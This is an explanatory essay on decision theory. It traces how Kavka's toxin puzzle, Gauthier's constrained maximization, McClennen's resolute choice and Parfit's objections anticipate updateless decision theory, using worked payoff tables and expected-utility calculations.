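# Gauthier's constrained maximization and McClennen's resolute choice as forerunners of updateless decision theory

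## The toxin puzzle and the problem of carrying out a plan

Some plans help the planner only if other people expect the planner to carry them out, and carrying them out then requires a sacrifice. Offers to return a favour and threats to retaliate are often like this. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. It has trouble with such plans if we evaluate each act only by what will follow from it. When the time comes to make the sacrifice, dropping the plan looks better than finishing it. Other people can foresee this, so they never give the planner the benefit that made the plan worth having.

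In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can carry out a beneficial commitment even when breaking it would benefit the agent more at the moment of acting. From 2009, writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, developed updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before any evidence came in. This theory leads to many of the same verdicts. Both bodies of work address older puzzles.

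### Two farmers

Hume described an example of this problem in the eighteenth century, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Two neighbours grow corn, and one crop ripens a day before the other. Each would profit from the other's labour, but neither feels any kindness toward his neighbour or trusts him to return help out of gratitude. Each works alone, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

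Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retells the story without the usual reasons for returning help. The narrator's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's in a fortnight, so the neighbour has to help first. After the harvest, the narrator will sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again. He is indifferent to his neighbour. He would most like to receive help and give none, would next prefer an exchange of help, and would least like to harvest alone. The neighbour would most like an exchange, would rather harvest alone than help without being helped in return, and knows everything the narrator knows.

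Suppose both men are straightforward maximizers, Gauthier's (1986) term in *Morals by agreement* for agents who at each moment pick the act with the best expected consequences from then on. In a fortnight the narrator will already have had his neighbour's help, and nothing he does can take it away. Helping in return will then be work with no benefit to him, since no future harvests or local reputation depend on it, so he will not help. The neighbour can work this out today. He expects to get nothing for a week's labour on the narrator's land, so he stays at home, and the two men harvest alone, a week apart.

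Giving his word would not help the narrator. Gauthier supposes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the narrator a poor deceiver, so only a sincere assurance would work. To assure someone sincerely that he will help, the narrator must intend to help and believe that he will. But he considers himself rational, and he knows that in a fortnight all his reasons will favour not helping. Yet he would gladly return the neighbour's help in order to get it, since he would still be better off than if he harvested alone.

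Hume's remedy was the convention of promising. Someone who makes a promise accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he breaks his word, which gives him a new, self-interested motive to keep it. The remedy works only among people who will go on dealing with one another, and the move to Florida removes that condition.

Gauthier rejects the reply that the narrator may be doing as well as a person like him can, while people who love their neighbours, value keeping their word or lie well do better. He thinks this reply wrongly treats rationality as a limit on what a farmer can do, like a weak back or a transparent face. A rational person is supposed to choose among the acts that are possible for him, and returning the help is possible. If a person takes his reasons from his aim and acts on them without error, it is odd that he should predictably do worse by that aim.

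### Prisoners, boxes and causal decision theory

The farmers face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a prosecutor holding two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. In the one-shot form of the game, they play only once, and neither sees the other's choice before choosing. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the row prisoner's ranking first.

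| | Column stays silent | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays silent** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row confesses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Column stays silent, Row gets 4 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If Column confesses, Row gets 2 by confessing and 1 by staying silent. Confessing is better for Row either way, so game theorists say it *dominates* silence. The same holds for Column. Two straightforward maximizers therefore both confess and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by staying silent. Staying silent is conventionally called "cooperating" and confessing "defecting", and the same names are used for the corresponding choices when the game is told with a different story.

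Hume's farmers move in turn, so the farmer who moves first has no dominant option. He would gladly help a partner who was going to help him back, and he refuses only because he predicts that the partner won't. The prisoners have no such reason to cooperate as long as neither can learn anything about the other.

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) presented another puzzle about prediction, invented by the physicist William Newcomb. The agent has enormous confidence in a being's power to predict the agent's choices. There are two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one, and the agent may take the opaque box alone or both. If the being predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside; if it predicted that the agent would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The being has already made its prediction, and the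 contents will not change.

Suppose the being is right 99 times in 100. An agent who treats its own choice as evidence about the box will expect $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two. Yet whatever is in the opaque box, taking both yields $1,000 more. Causal decision theory sides with the second thought. It is the theory that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, and David Lewis's 1981 formula for it, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is:

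EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A)

Here A is an act, U measures how good an outcome is, and each Kᵢ is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The agent weights each hypothesis by its probability P(Kᵢ), which is the same for every act. In Newcomb's problem the hypotheses reduce to "the box is full" and "the box is empty". If the first has probability *p*, and money stands in for utility, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the value of *p*.

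People who take one box nonetheless tend to end up richer. Causal decision theorists accept this but reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and separately Lewis, observed that if the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma are psychological twins, each faces a Newcomb problem, with the twin's choice in place of the being's prediction. Under causal decision theory, each should still confess, because neither twin's silence causes the other's.

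### Kavka's offer

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case about one person's intention, with no partner or predictor. An eccentric billionaire offers someone one million dollars for *intending*, at midnight tonight, to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make the person painfully ill for a day, but it would not endanger their life or have lasting effects. A brain scanner, which the person trusts completely, will determine whether they have the intention. If they do, the money will be in their bank account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking. The contract does not require them to drink the toxin, so they are free to take the money and change their mind.

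Someone who plans at midnight to collect the money and then pour the toxin away does not intend to drink it. At most they intend to intend, and the scanner will not detect an intention to drink. They could instead plan to drink the toxin, since a day's illness is minor compared with a million. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in their account or not, and drinking cannot change that. They can foresee tonight that drinking will be pointless, which again undermines the intention to drink.

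The recipient might next try to create a reason to drink. They could promise someone unforgiving that they will drink, sign a contract giving all their assets to a political party they detest if they don't, or hire a hitman to punish them for failing. Any of these would give them a reason to drink, and with it a real intention. But the contract excludes all such outside incentives, as well as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and forgetting the relevant facts. Kavka also considers a promise to oneself, which might work for people who never release themselves from such promises, but he stipulates that the recipient is not one of them. As midnight approaches, the recipient can only mutter "I will drink that toxin" through gritted teeth.

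In Kavka's story, the agent's last hope is that the puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem. If past recipients won the money when, and only when, they went on to drink, drinking would at least be a sign of having won. A private investigator rules this out by reporting either that there were no past recipients or that the winners drank less often than the losers. The two puzzles also differ in what the agent knows when it acts. Newcomb's agent chooses without knowing what is in the opaque box, so its choice can still be evidence about the contents. Kavka's agent can check its bank balance before lunch, so by the afternoon, treating the act as evidence gives it no more reason to drink than causal decision theory does.

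Kavka gives a two-part explanation of why the intention to drink the toxin is so hard to form. The first part concerns what intentions are. Kavka takes them to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its possible consequences that the agent values. The recipient of the offer has no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, so on this view they cannot form the intention at will. Kavka compares this with belief, since people also cannot believe something against the evidence at will to get a reward. If intentions were instead inner performances or orders to oneself, the recipient would only have to perform the act or give the order at midnight.

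Kavka also argues that reasons to intend an act can differ from reasons to do it. They usually coincide, since people mostly form an intention because they want to do the thing. Here there is no reason to drink and, as Kavka puts it, a million reasons to intend to. People judge an intention both by its effects and by whether the intended act makes sense, and here the two tests give opposite results. The agent must therefore act irrationally, intend irrationally, or lose some other part of their good sense, such as the correct belief that the money does not depend on drinking.

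Kavka's argument depends mostly on the first of these points, which is easier to doubt than it looks. It shows that the recipient cannot intend to drink the toxin without seeing some reason to drink it, but it leaves open what counts as a reason. Kavka looks for one in the act and its consequences, and an opponent could look elsewhere, for instance in the plan to which the act belongs.

### From nuclear threats to a vial of toxin

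Kavka had already met the problem in his work on nuclear deterrence, and the toxin puzzle grew out of a conversation with the philosopher Tyler Burge about that work. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation, N, that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. N expects a bluff to leak, so it must really intend to retaliate. It also recognizes that if the attack came, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill many millions of innocent people and might, through fallout, destroy the human race.

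Kavka argues that it is right for N to form the intention to retaliate, although it would be wrong to act on it. Most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also has what he calls autonomous effects, which do not depend on anyone's performing the act. It keeps the other side from attacking, and if it succeeds, there is never any retaliation. But a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, though a vengeful one easily could. Anyone who did form it would either fail to treat the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, and so not be moral, or treat them as conclusive and remain disposed to retaliate anyway, and so not be rational. Kavka concludes that a good agent in N's position may have a duty to try to corrupt itself, for example through re-education that would give it worse values and make its threat credible.

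He explains the problem by saying that an intention belongs to two acts. It is the last stage of the act of forming it and the first stage of the intended act. Forming the intention to retaliate serves N's ends but retaliating does not, so how one judges the intention depends on which act one treats it as part of.

The toxin puzzle keeps this structure but drops nearly everything else, including morality, the enemy and the condition attached to the intention. N's intention is conditional, so N may reasonably hope never to face the choice it has prepared for. But anyone who wins the billionaire's million will have to choose the next afternoon whether to drink the toxin.

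### Can a rational agent win the million?

Kavka's analysis suggests that a fully rational agent cannot form the intention to drink the toxin, at least without the tricks that the contract forbids. The agent sees that there will be no reason to drink, so does not form the intention and does not get the money. By the same reasoning, Gauthier's narrator harvests alone. This answer is consistent, but it implies that rational people forgo large gains that less rational people could collect.

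Someone unwilling to accept that consequence may hold that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational. Kavka's self-corrupting deterrer is a similar case, involving morality instead of rationality. A defender of causal decision theory can treat Newcomb's problem in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational. On this view, someone offered the money for intending to drink the toxin should become, by some means the contract allows, a person who believes that drinking makes sense. The belief would be well worth having even though it is false. But the person would then drink the toxin for no good reason, because planning in advance to give up the belief after being paid and before drinking would prevent them from forming the intention.

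Gauthier defends the remaining possibility, which is that a person who had good reason to form the intention to drink the toxin acts rationally in drinking it, even though the million is already in the bank.

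## Constrained maximization and resolute choice

In chapter VI of *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier approaches the problem by asking what kind of person it is most beneficial to be. He takes up the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees why people make agreements but doubts that they have reason to keep one when breaking it would benefit them more. Hobbes replied that other people will not knowingly make agreements with someone who thinks this way. Gauthier develops this reply into a calculation that compares what a person can expect from each of two dispositions, or settled ways of choosing.

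### Two kinds of maximizer

Gauthier's alternative to the straightforward maximizer is the constrained maximizer, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate when this leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated, even if she would gain more by defecting. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) reduces Gauthier's long definition to a test for two-person cases. The constrained maximizer estimates how likely the other person is to cooperate, uses that to work out what cooperating is worth to her, and compares the result with what she would get if neither cooperated.

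Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with the numbers from 4 to 1 as utilities. Suppose a constrained maximizer thinks the other prisoner will stay silent with probability *x*. Her expected utility from staying silent is 3*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x*. If both confess she gets 2, so she stays silent whenever *x* is above 1/2. A straightforward maximizer confesses because confessing is worth one more than silence whatever *x* is. The constrained maximizer makes that comparison only if she expects the other prisoner to confess.

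Constrained and straightforward maximizers often behave alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both may cooperate for the sake of later rounds. But as McClennen (1988) points out in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, only a constrained maximizer will still cooperate on the last round, provided she expects the other player to be one too.

Gauthier also wants the constrained maximizer to cooperate only in arrangements that come close to a fair division of the benefits. If others knew that she would accept anything slightly better than non-cooperation, they would never offer her more than that.

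### When constraint pays

Gauthier first assumes that people are transparent, meaning that everyone can read their dispositions. A constrained maximizer then cooperates with other constrained maximizers and defects against straightforward maximizers. Nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximizer, so she does no worse than he does when either of them meets one, and she does better overall if she has any chance of meeting someone like herself. If people were opaque, the straightforward maximizer would do better, since he could pass for a cooperator and take advantage of those who believed him.

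Real people are neither transparent nor opaque. Derek Parfit had noticed that an earlier version of Gauthier's argument assumed transparency, and Gauthier responded by assuming translucency, which means that others can detect a person's disposition "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the calculation from a 1990 reprint of Gauthier's text. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation u'', non-cooperation u', and falling victim to an exploiter 0, with 1 > u'' > u' > 0. Three probabilities matter:

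- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognize him while he recognizes her, so that he exploits her.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Everyone can count on u' unless something better or worse happens. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability *r*, and with probability *p* they then cooperate, which adds u'' − u'. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* he exploits her, which costs her u'. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u' whenever he meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her. So:

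EU(constrained) = u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

EU(straightforward) = u' + rq(1 − u')

For constraint to pay, the first sum must be larger than the second. We can cancel u', move both terms containing *q* to the right, and divide by rq(u'' − u'), which gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')]

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects what constrained maximizers lose to exploiters, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

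Suppose cooperation is worth 2/3, non-cooperation is worth 1/3, and half the population is constrained. The first term is then (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the second is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If constrained maximizers recognize each other 90 per cent of the time and are exploited by 20 per cent of the straightforward maximizers they meet, their expected utility is 0.45, against 0.40 for straightforward maximizers. If they are exploited by 40 per cent instead, the figures are about 0.42 and 0.47, and constraint is no longer the better disposition.

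With these payoffs the threshold is 1 + 1/*r*. It is 11 when one person in ten is constrained, and it falls toward 2 as the share approaches one. So if *p* is more than twice *q*, a newcomer who wants to exploit a population of constrained maximizers does worse than they do, and the population can be stable, as Gauthier claims. But the first few constrained maximizers among exploiters would need to be extremely good judges of character. Gauthier accepts that the argument depends on this skill, and thinks that people who neglect to develop it are the irrational ones. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, objects that Gauthier assumes the skill exists without explaining how people acquire it.

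Translucency can also give a straightforward maximizer reason to cooperate. In the model in *Translucent Players* (2016), cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. A player cooperates if and only if αβb > c, where β is the probability that the partner cooperates and α is the probability that the partner would notice a switch to defection and defect too. Such a player cooperates because defecting would probably lose them the partner's help. Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates even when her own act can no longer affect what her partner does.

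### Where the critics press

Mintoff describes a gap in the argument that several earlier critics had noticed. Suppose two constrained maximizers can read each other perfectly, so each knows that the other will cooperate if she expects cooperation. This doesn't determine whether either will cooperate, since each may be waiting for the other. We could redefine a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers, but that would be circular. Richmond Campbell proposed that constrained maximizers look for some separate trait in each other, such as readiness to return cooperation when moving second.

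Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* (2016) suggests another way out. He imagines two footballers who must choose left or right at the same moment. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, 11 per cent if both go right, and none otherwise. If each asks "What should I do, given what I expect of him?", neither has a decisive reason to go right. If they ask "What should we do?", it is obvious that both should go right. Sugden thinks constrained maximization is close to this second way of reasoning. That would get Gauthier's agents past the waiting, although it gives them a new form of reasoning as well as a new disposition.

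The share *r* causes a different difficulty. Gauthier has each person choose a disposition while taking everyone else's as fixed, but if everyone is working out which disposition to adopt, nobody can know *r* in advance. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on one's own. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, repairs the model by adding a case that Gauthier ignored, in which a constrained maximizer takes advantage of another by mistake. The same doubt about fixed dispositions still leads Franssen to conclude that the argument arguably holds only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers.

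Exclusion is also harder in groups larger than two. Sobel constructs a three-person prisoner's dilemma in which two constrained maximizers know that the third player will confess. Each of the two gets 3 if they both stay silent and 2 if all three confess, so by Gauthier's test they stay silent. The third player does better by confessing than he would by joining them, even though everyone knows his disposition. Uzan-Milofsky makes a related point about athletes who have agreed not to take steroids. An athlete who suspects a single rival of cheating cannot retaliate against that rival alone, because taking the drug himself would affect all his rivals. Gauthier's inequality shows that constraint can benefit people who interact in pairs and can refuse to deal with each other.

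### Three ways to follow a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) defends something similar but starts from a single agent whose preferences change partway through a plan, rather than from agreements between people.

Suppose someone enters a draw with a 66 per cent chance of getting nothing and a 34 per cent chance of reaching a choice between $2,400 for sure and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. Offered that choice by itself, many people would take the sure money. But before the draw, planning to take the sure money gives a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, while planning to gamble gives a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 (34/100 × 33/34 = 33/100). Many of the same people prefer the 33 per cent chance. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953, and *The Allais Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, uses the same odds with prizes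 of $24,000 and $27,000.

Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, preferring the sure money means u($2,400) > 33/34 × u($2,500). Multiplying both sides by 34/100 gives 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500), so the plan to take the sure money should also look better before the draw. A person with the Allais preferences instead prefers the plan to gamble before the draw, but prefers the $2,400 once the choice arrives.

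The three kinds of chooser respond differently to an offer, made before the draw, to remove the sure option for a $5 fee.

| Chooser | Before the draw | If the choice arrives | Prospect, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to gamble and sees no need for the offer | Takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, which they ranked lower |
| Sophisticated | Foresees the change of mind and pays $5 | Gambles, having no alternative | 33% chance of $2,500, minus $5 whatever happens |
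| Resolute | Plans to gamble and pays nothing | Gambles | 33% chance of $2,500 |

Sophisticated choosers pay for such a device only if they prefer the gamble by enough to justify the fee. If none is for sale, they plan to take the $2,400, since they know they would not carry out the other plan. Naive choosers can lose money outright. If their ticket entitles them to the $2,400 and a dealer charges $5 for each exchange, they will pay to swap it for the gamble before the draw, then pay again to swap it back if the choice arrives.

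Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains the differences through three conditions that McClennen placed on planning. One is dynamic consistency, which requires a plan that is acceptable at the start to stay acceptable as the agent carries it out. The naive chooser violates it. Another requires the agent to reach the same outcome whether they settle everything in one choice or choose in steps. Sophisticated choosers without the $5 device violate this, because they would gamble if they had to decide everything in advance but take the $2,400 if they choose in steps.

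The remaining condition is separability, the principle that a later choice should ignore branches of the decision tree that can no longer be reached. Someone who follows it treats the choice between the $2,400 and the gamble as if it were new. The resolute chooser gives up this principle and follows the plan made before the draw.

McClennen's argument for resolute choice is pragmatic. By the agent's own ranking at the start, the resolute chooser gets a better prospect than the naive one and gets it using fewer resources than the sophisticated one. McClennen concludes that an agent who cares about results should give up separability. Following the philosopher David Velleman, Verbeek objects that success is a fair test of an act or a plan, but that someone who picks a standard of rational choice because it succeeds is already relying on such a standard, which is the thing in dispute. This objection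 also applies to orthodox theorists, who appeal to success when they argue that people with circular preferences are irrational because a trader could drain them of money.

### A resolute partner

In a two-player game from McClennen's 1985 paper *Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice*, both players have ordinary preferences that stay the same throughout, so their trouble can't be blamed on their preferences, as the Allais chooser's could be. The second player sees the first player's move before replying. Each pair lists the first player's payoff first.

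| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the first player cooperates, a second player who respects separability will take 4 rather than 3 and leave the first player with 1. The first player foresees this and defects, the second player defects too, and each gets 2. Suppose instead that the second player is resolved to return cooperation, and the first player expects this. The first player then cooperates and gets 4, and the resolute second player gets 3 instead of 2. Gauthier's two farmers are in the same position, since the neighbour who must help first prefers an exchange of help to any other outcome.

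The second player gains from being resolute only if the first player believes they are. If the first player thinks the second is resolute with probability *x*, and will defect if not, the expected payoff from cooperating is 4*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 3*x*, which exceeds 2 only when *x* is above 1/3. McClennen's theory thus requires something like translucency when a second person is involved, whereas the Allais chooser only has to know their own intentions.

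### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the axioms of expected utility theory by showing how people who violate them can end up paying for what they could have kept for free. Resolute choosers seem to escape this exploitation, so he considers possible accounts of what being resolute involves and finds a fault in each.

Resolute agents may act against their preferences at the moment of choice, which Gustafsson considers irrational because those preferences already take in everything the agent cares about. The plan may have been better than having no plan, but that comparison is no longer relevant by the time the agent wants to abandon it. Alternatively, resolute agents may lose the ability to deviate. That is hard to believe of someone who has merely made a plan, and if it were true, making the plan would be an extra option like the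 $5 device, and might also have a cost.

Gustafsson finds another account in McClennen's work of 1985 and 1990, on which adopting a plan changes the agent's later preferences. He replies that if people must change their preferences to avoid losing money, their original preferences still look irrational. He adds that this change, too, would be an extra option that might have a drawback. On other accounts, the agent cares about steadfastness itself. Gustafsson says that if this is a separate, higher-order preference, it belongs among the agent's overall preferences from the start. If it is already among them, he sees no reason for it, because merely having made a plan is no reason to keep to it. He also considers agents who keep to a plan unless they prefer to drop it, but these agents would take the $2,400.

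The economist Mark Machina offered a case where looking back seems reasonable. A mother has one treat for two children, does not mind which of them gets it, and prefers tossing a coin to choosing herself. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now wants her to have the treat because of a toss that is already over. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. The mother can therefore respect separability and still honour the toss.

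McClennen answers the charge that the resolute agent acts against his preferences in a note to the 1988 paper, where he writes that a rational agent never acts contrary to the preferences he has for actions at the time of choice. The resolute agent overrides only a ranking of outcomes considered apart from the plan. In another note, McClennen calls preferences that vary with context useful in some situations "and hence rational". On this view, the resolute chooser can prefer the gamble as part of the plan and still prefer $2,400 in a fresh choice, without giving up either preference. He would keep to the plan because it offered the better prospect, and would not need to value steadfastness for its own sake.

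Gustafsson would answer that this reason no longer applies once the draw is over. But that is true only if reasons must come from what is still ahead, which McClennen denies. Gustafsson still has some advantage in the Allais case, since the agent could avoid the difficulty by having more orderly preferences. He loses this advantage in the two-player game, because nobody thinks the second player should stop preferring 4 to 3, and an agent who respects separability predictably gets 2.

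### McClennen's comparison with Gauthier

The two theories developed side by side. Gauthier's *Maximization Constrained* and McClennen's paper on the prisoner's dilemma were neighbouring chapters in a 1985 collection. In the 1988 paper, McClennen agrees with Gauthier that cooperation can be rational for individuals, and does not appeal to the interests of the group. McClennen argues that rational people who know their partners are rational owe it to themselves to cooperate, since each advances their own interests by doing so.

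Gauthier and McClennen differ over what happens at the moment of action. McClennen reads Gauthier as defending a disposition from the standpoint of someone who has not yet adopted it. On this reading, the disposition benefits the agent by giving her better opportunities, even though she then forgoes the act that would benefit her most. McClennen thinks "constrained maximizer" is a misleading name for a resolute agent, who maximizes without constraint over the available actions and departs only from a ranking of outcomes considered separately.

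*Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) considers two readings of the constrained maximizer's disposition. If it is a fixed mechanism that makes her cooperate whatever she now prefers, it is hard to call her cooperation voluntary or rational. If it is a new and stronger preference for cooperating with people like herself, she is doing what she most wants, and nothing constrains her. MacIntosh recommends the second reading. McClennen's account is close to it, except that the resolute agent prefers the cooperative act because of the plan and its benefits, not because of an added taste for cooperation. Gauthier in 1986 instead relied on the principle that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to have. Parfit rejected this principle, and Gauthier revised it in 1994.

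## Does a good disposition make the act rational? Parfit's objection and Gauthier's revision

Gauthier's inequality can show at most that constraint is the better disposition to have. To conclude that a constrained maximizer acts rationally when she keeps an agreement that she could profitably break, he also needs the principle that Parfit rejected, which is premise 2 of his 1986 argument:

1. When people are translucent enough, constrained maximization serves a person better than any other disposition, so it is the rational one to have.
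2. If a person's disposition to choose is rational, the choices that express it are rational too.
3. So a constrained maximizer chooses rationally when she cooperates, even if defecting would pay her more.

Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls premise 2 the Inheritance Principle. He notes that it only requires the verdicts on the disposition and the act to agree, so a straightforward maximizer could accept it and argue in reverse that because keeping the agreement is irrational, the disposition to keep it is irrational too. Gauthier avoids this by separately assessing the disposition by how well it serves the person who has it. But if we assess the act by the same measure, keeping the agreement is worse than breaking it. We have no reason to expect the verdicts to match when we judge both the disposition and the act by how well they serve the same aim.

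### The coconut

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tests this kind of inference with a story about two men on a desert island, each of whom can read the other's dispositions perfectly. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out his threats even when doing so will be worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he enslaves the other man by threatening to explode it. The slave can't save himself by killing the threat-fulfiller, because the bomb goes off unless the threat-fulfiller regularly dials a secret number.

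The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to a threat, whatever the consequences. The bomb's owner will see the change and realize that further threats would only get them both killed. There is a small risk that the owner will make one anyway, but the slave will almost certainly gain his freedom. It is therefore in the slave's interest to acquire this disposition and the belief that ignoring threats is always rational.

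Then, by bad luck, the owner forgets about the change for a moment and, wanting a coconut that the threat-ignorer has just picked, repeats his usual threat. The threat-ignorer knows that refusing means death, but he refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

The man had the best disposition available to him and acted on it, so the Inheritance Principle implies that refusing was rational. Parfit thinks refusing was irrational, since it was disastrous for the man and better for no one. He calls the man "rationally irrational", meaning that the act was irrational but the man is not an irrational person, because he had good reason to acquire the belief he acted on.

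Parfit says the same about promises. It may be in a person's interest to become trustworthy, and even to believe that keeping a costly promise is rational, but this does not make the belief true. Acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts, so one can be in a person's interest when the other is not. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit quotes Gauthier's reply to the coconut case, "We are unmoved", from *Morals by agreement*. LessWrong writers argued over the case again in 2010.

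In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threatening him becomes pointless. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier called such acts rational because they convince the robber that the man is beyond threats. Parfit answers that the robber might have seen him take the drug and know what it does. Burning the manuscripts would then achieve nothing, but it would still express an advantageous disposition.

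A defender of the Inheritance Principle could limit it to acts that other people must expect if the disposition is to work. That would exclude burning the manuscripts but still include refusing to hand over the coconut.

### Judging a way of deliberating

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier imagines an opponent, much like Parfit, who says that returning help isn't rational but that Hume's farmer should convince himself it is. Gauthier thinks this view is appealing because of a parallel with belief. Whether a belief is true does not depend on how anyone reasons, so a person can sometimes benefit from reasoning badly and believing something false. The opponent assumes that acts also have a standard independent of reasoning, which Gauthier calls "success". An act is successful if, at the time of acting, it is part of the life that will go best for the agent.

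Gauthier sees no reason to give success this role. A person wants her life to go well, and her way of deliberating affects her life through both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. If the farmer will deliberate in a fortnight in a way that leads him to return the help, he can sincerely assure his neighbour today that he will return it. Gauthier therefore calls a way of deliberating rational if and only if using it does the most for the agent's life, counting both kinds of effect, and he calls an act rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

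Gauthier admits that his opponent's position is consistent, but he objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, and he thinks we should prefer an account that does not. This claim is weaker than the one he needed in 1986. Parfit would reject this one too, since he sees nothing wrong with a theory that sometimes requires people to stop believing it.

### Which commitments bind

Gauthier still has to specify when an earlier commitment should restrict a later choice. He begins with what he calls intentional compatibility. An act is intentionally compatible with a person's earlier acts if she could have done each of them intentionally while consciously intending the later act. For example, leaving a ticket to Boston unused is compatible with buying it, because the buyer could have bought it without meaning to fly. But if she has sincerely assured a neighbour of help, withholding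 it is incompatible with her assurance, because she could not have given that assurance while intending not to help.

If rational people could choose only compatible acts, they would have to keep every foolish promise. Gauthier describes a man who sincerely promises to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Missing the meeting would barely inconvenience the other person, so he should break the promise.

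Gauthier then considers requiring an act to be compatible only with earlier acts that were rational. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something when he should know that the owner would take $50. The offer was not rational, so under this rule he could take the object and refuse to pay. But an owner who knew that the buyer reasoned this way would be foolish to deal with him, and the buyer would lose a purchase that was worth making even at $100.

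In the test Gauthier settles on, the agent estimates how well her life will go if she takes the best act compatible with her commitment, and how well it would have gone if she had never made it. She keeps the commitment if doing so is at least as good. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and she does whatever is best from now on. The buyer pays the $100, since he is still better off than if he had made no offer, and the man with the interview stays at home.

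Gauthier applies the same comparison to the toxin puzzle. A person who drinks will have a million dollars and a day's illness, and if she had not intended to drink, she would have had neither. She prefers having both, so she should drink. She can work this out the night before, so she can form the intention that Kavka thought a rational person could not.

To make this less strange, Gauthier imagines that the donor would accept a mechanical guarantee, in which the person spends the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would think a million dollars worth a miserable night and a day's illness, and simply deciding to drink would get the money without the miserable night. But the example only shows that it would be worth arranging to swallow the toxin. An opponent can agree and still say that a person who is free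 to pour it away should do so. Gauthier replies that a rational agent would then have the task of "outwitting her own rationality".

The result is different for threats. Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and the one who lives further along it stops contributing, expecting the other to maintain it anyway. The other farmer threatens to let the lane decay, though he would rather maintain it alone than have no usable lane. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he is worse off than if he had never made it, so he should not carry it out. He can foresee this, so he cannot make the threat sincerely.

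By the same comparison, the man should hand over the coconut after all. Refusing would kill him, whereas without the disposition he would have lived as a slave, a life that Parfit stipulates was still worth living.

### The chancy harvest

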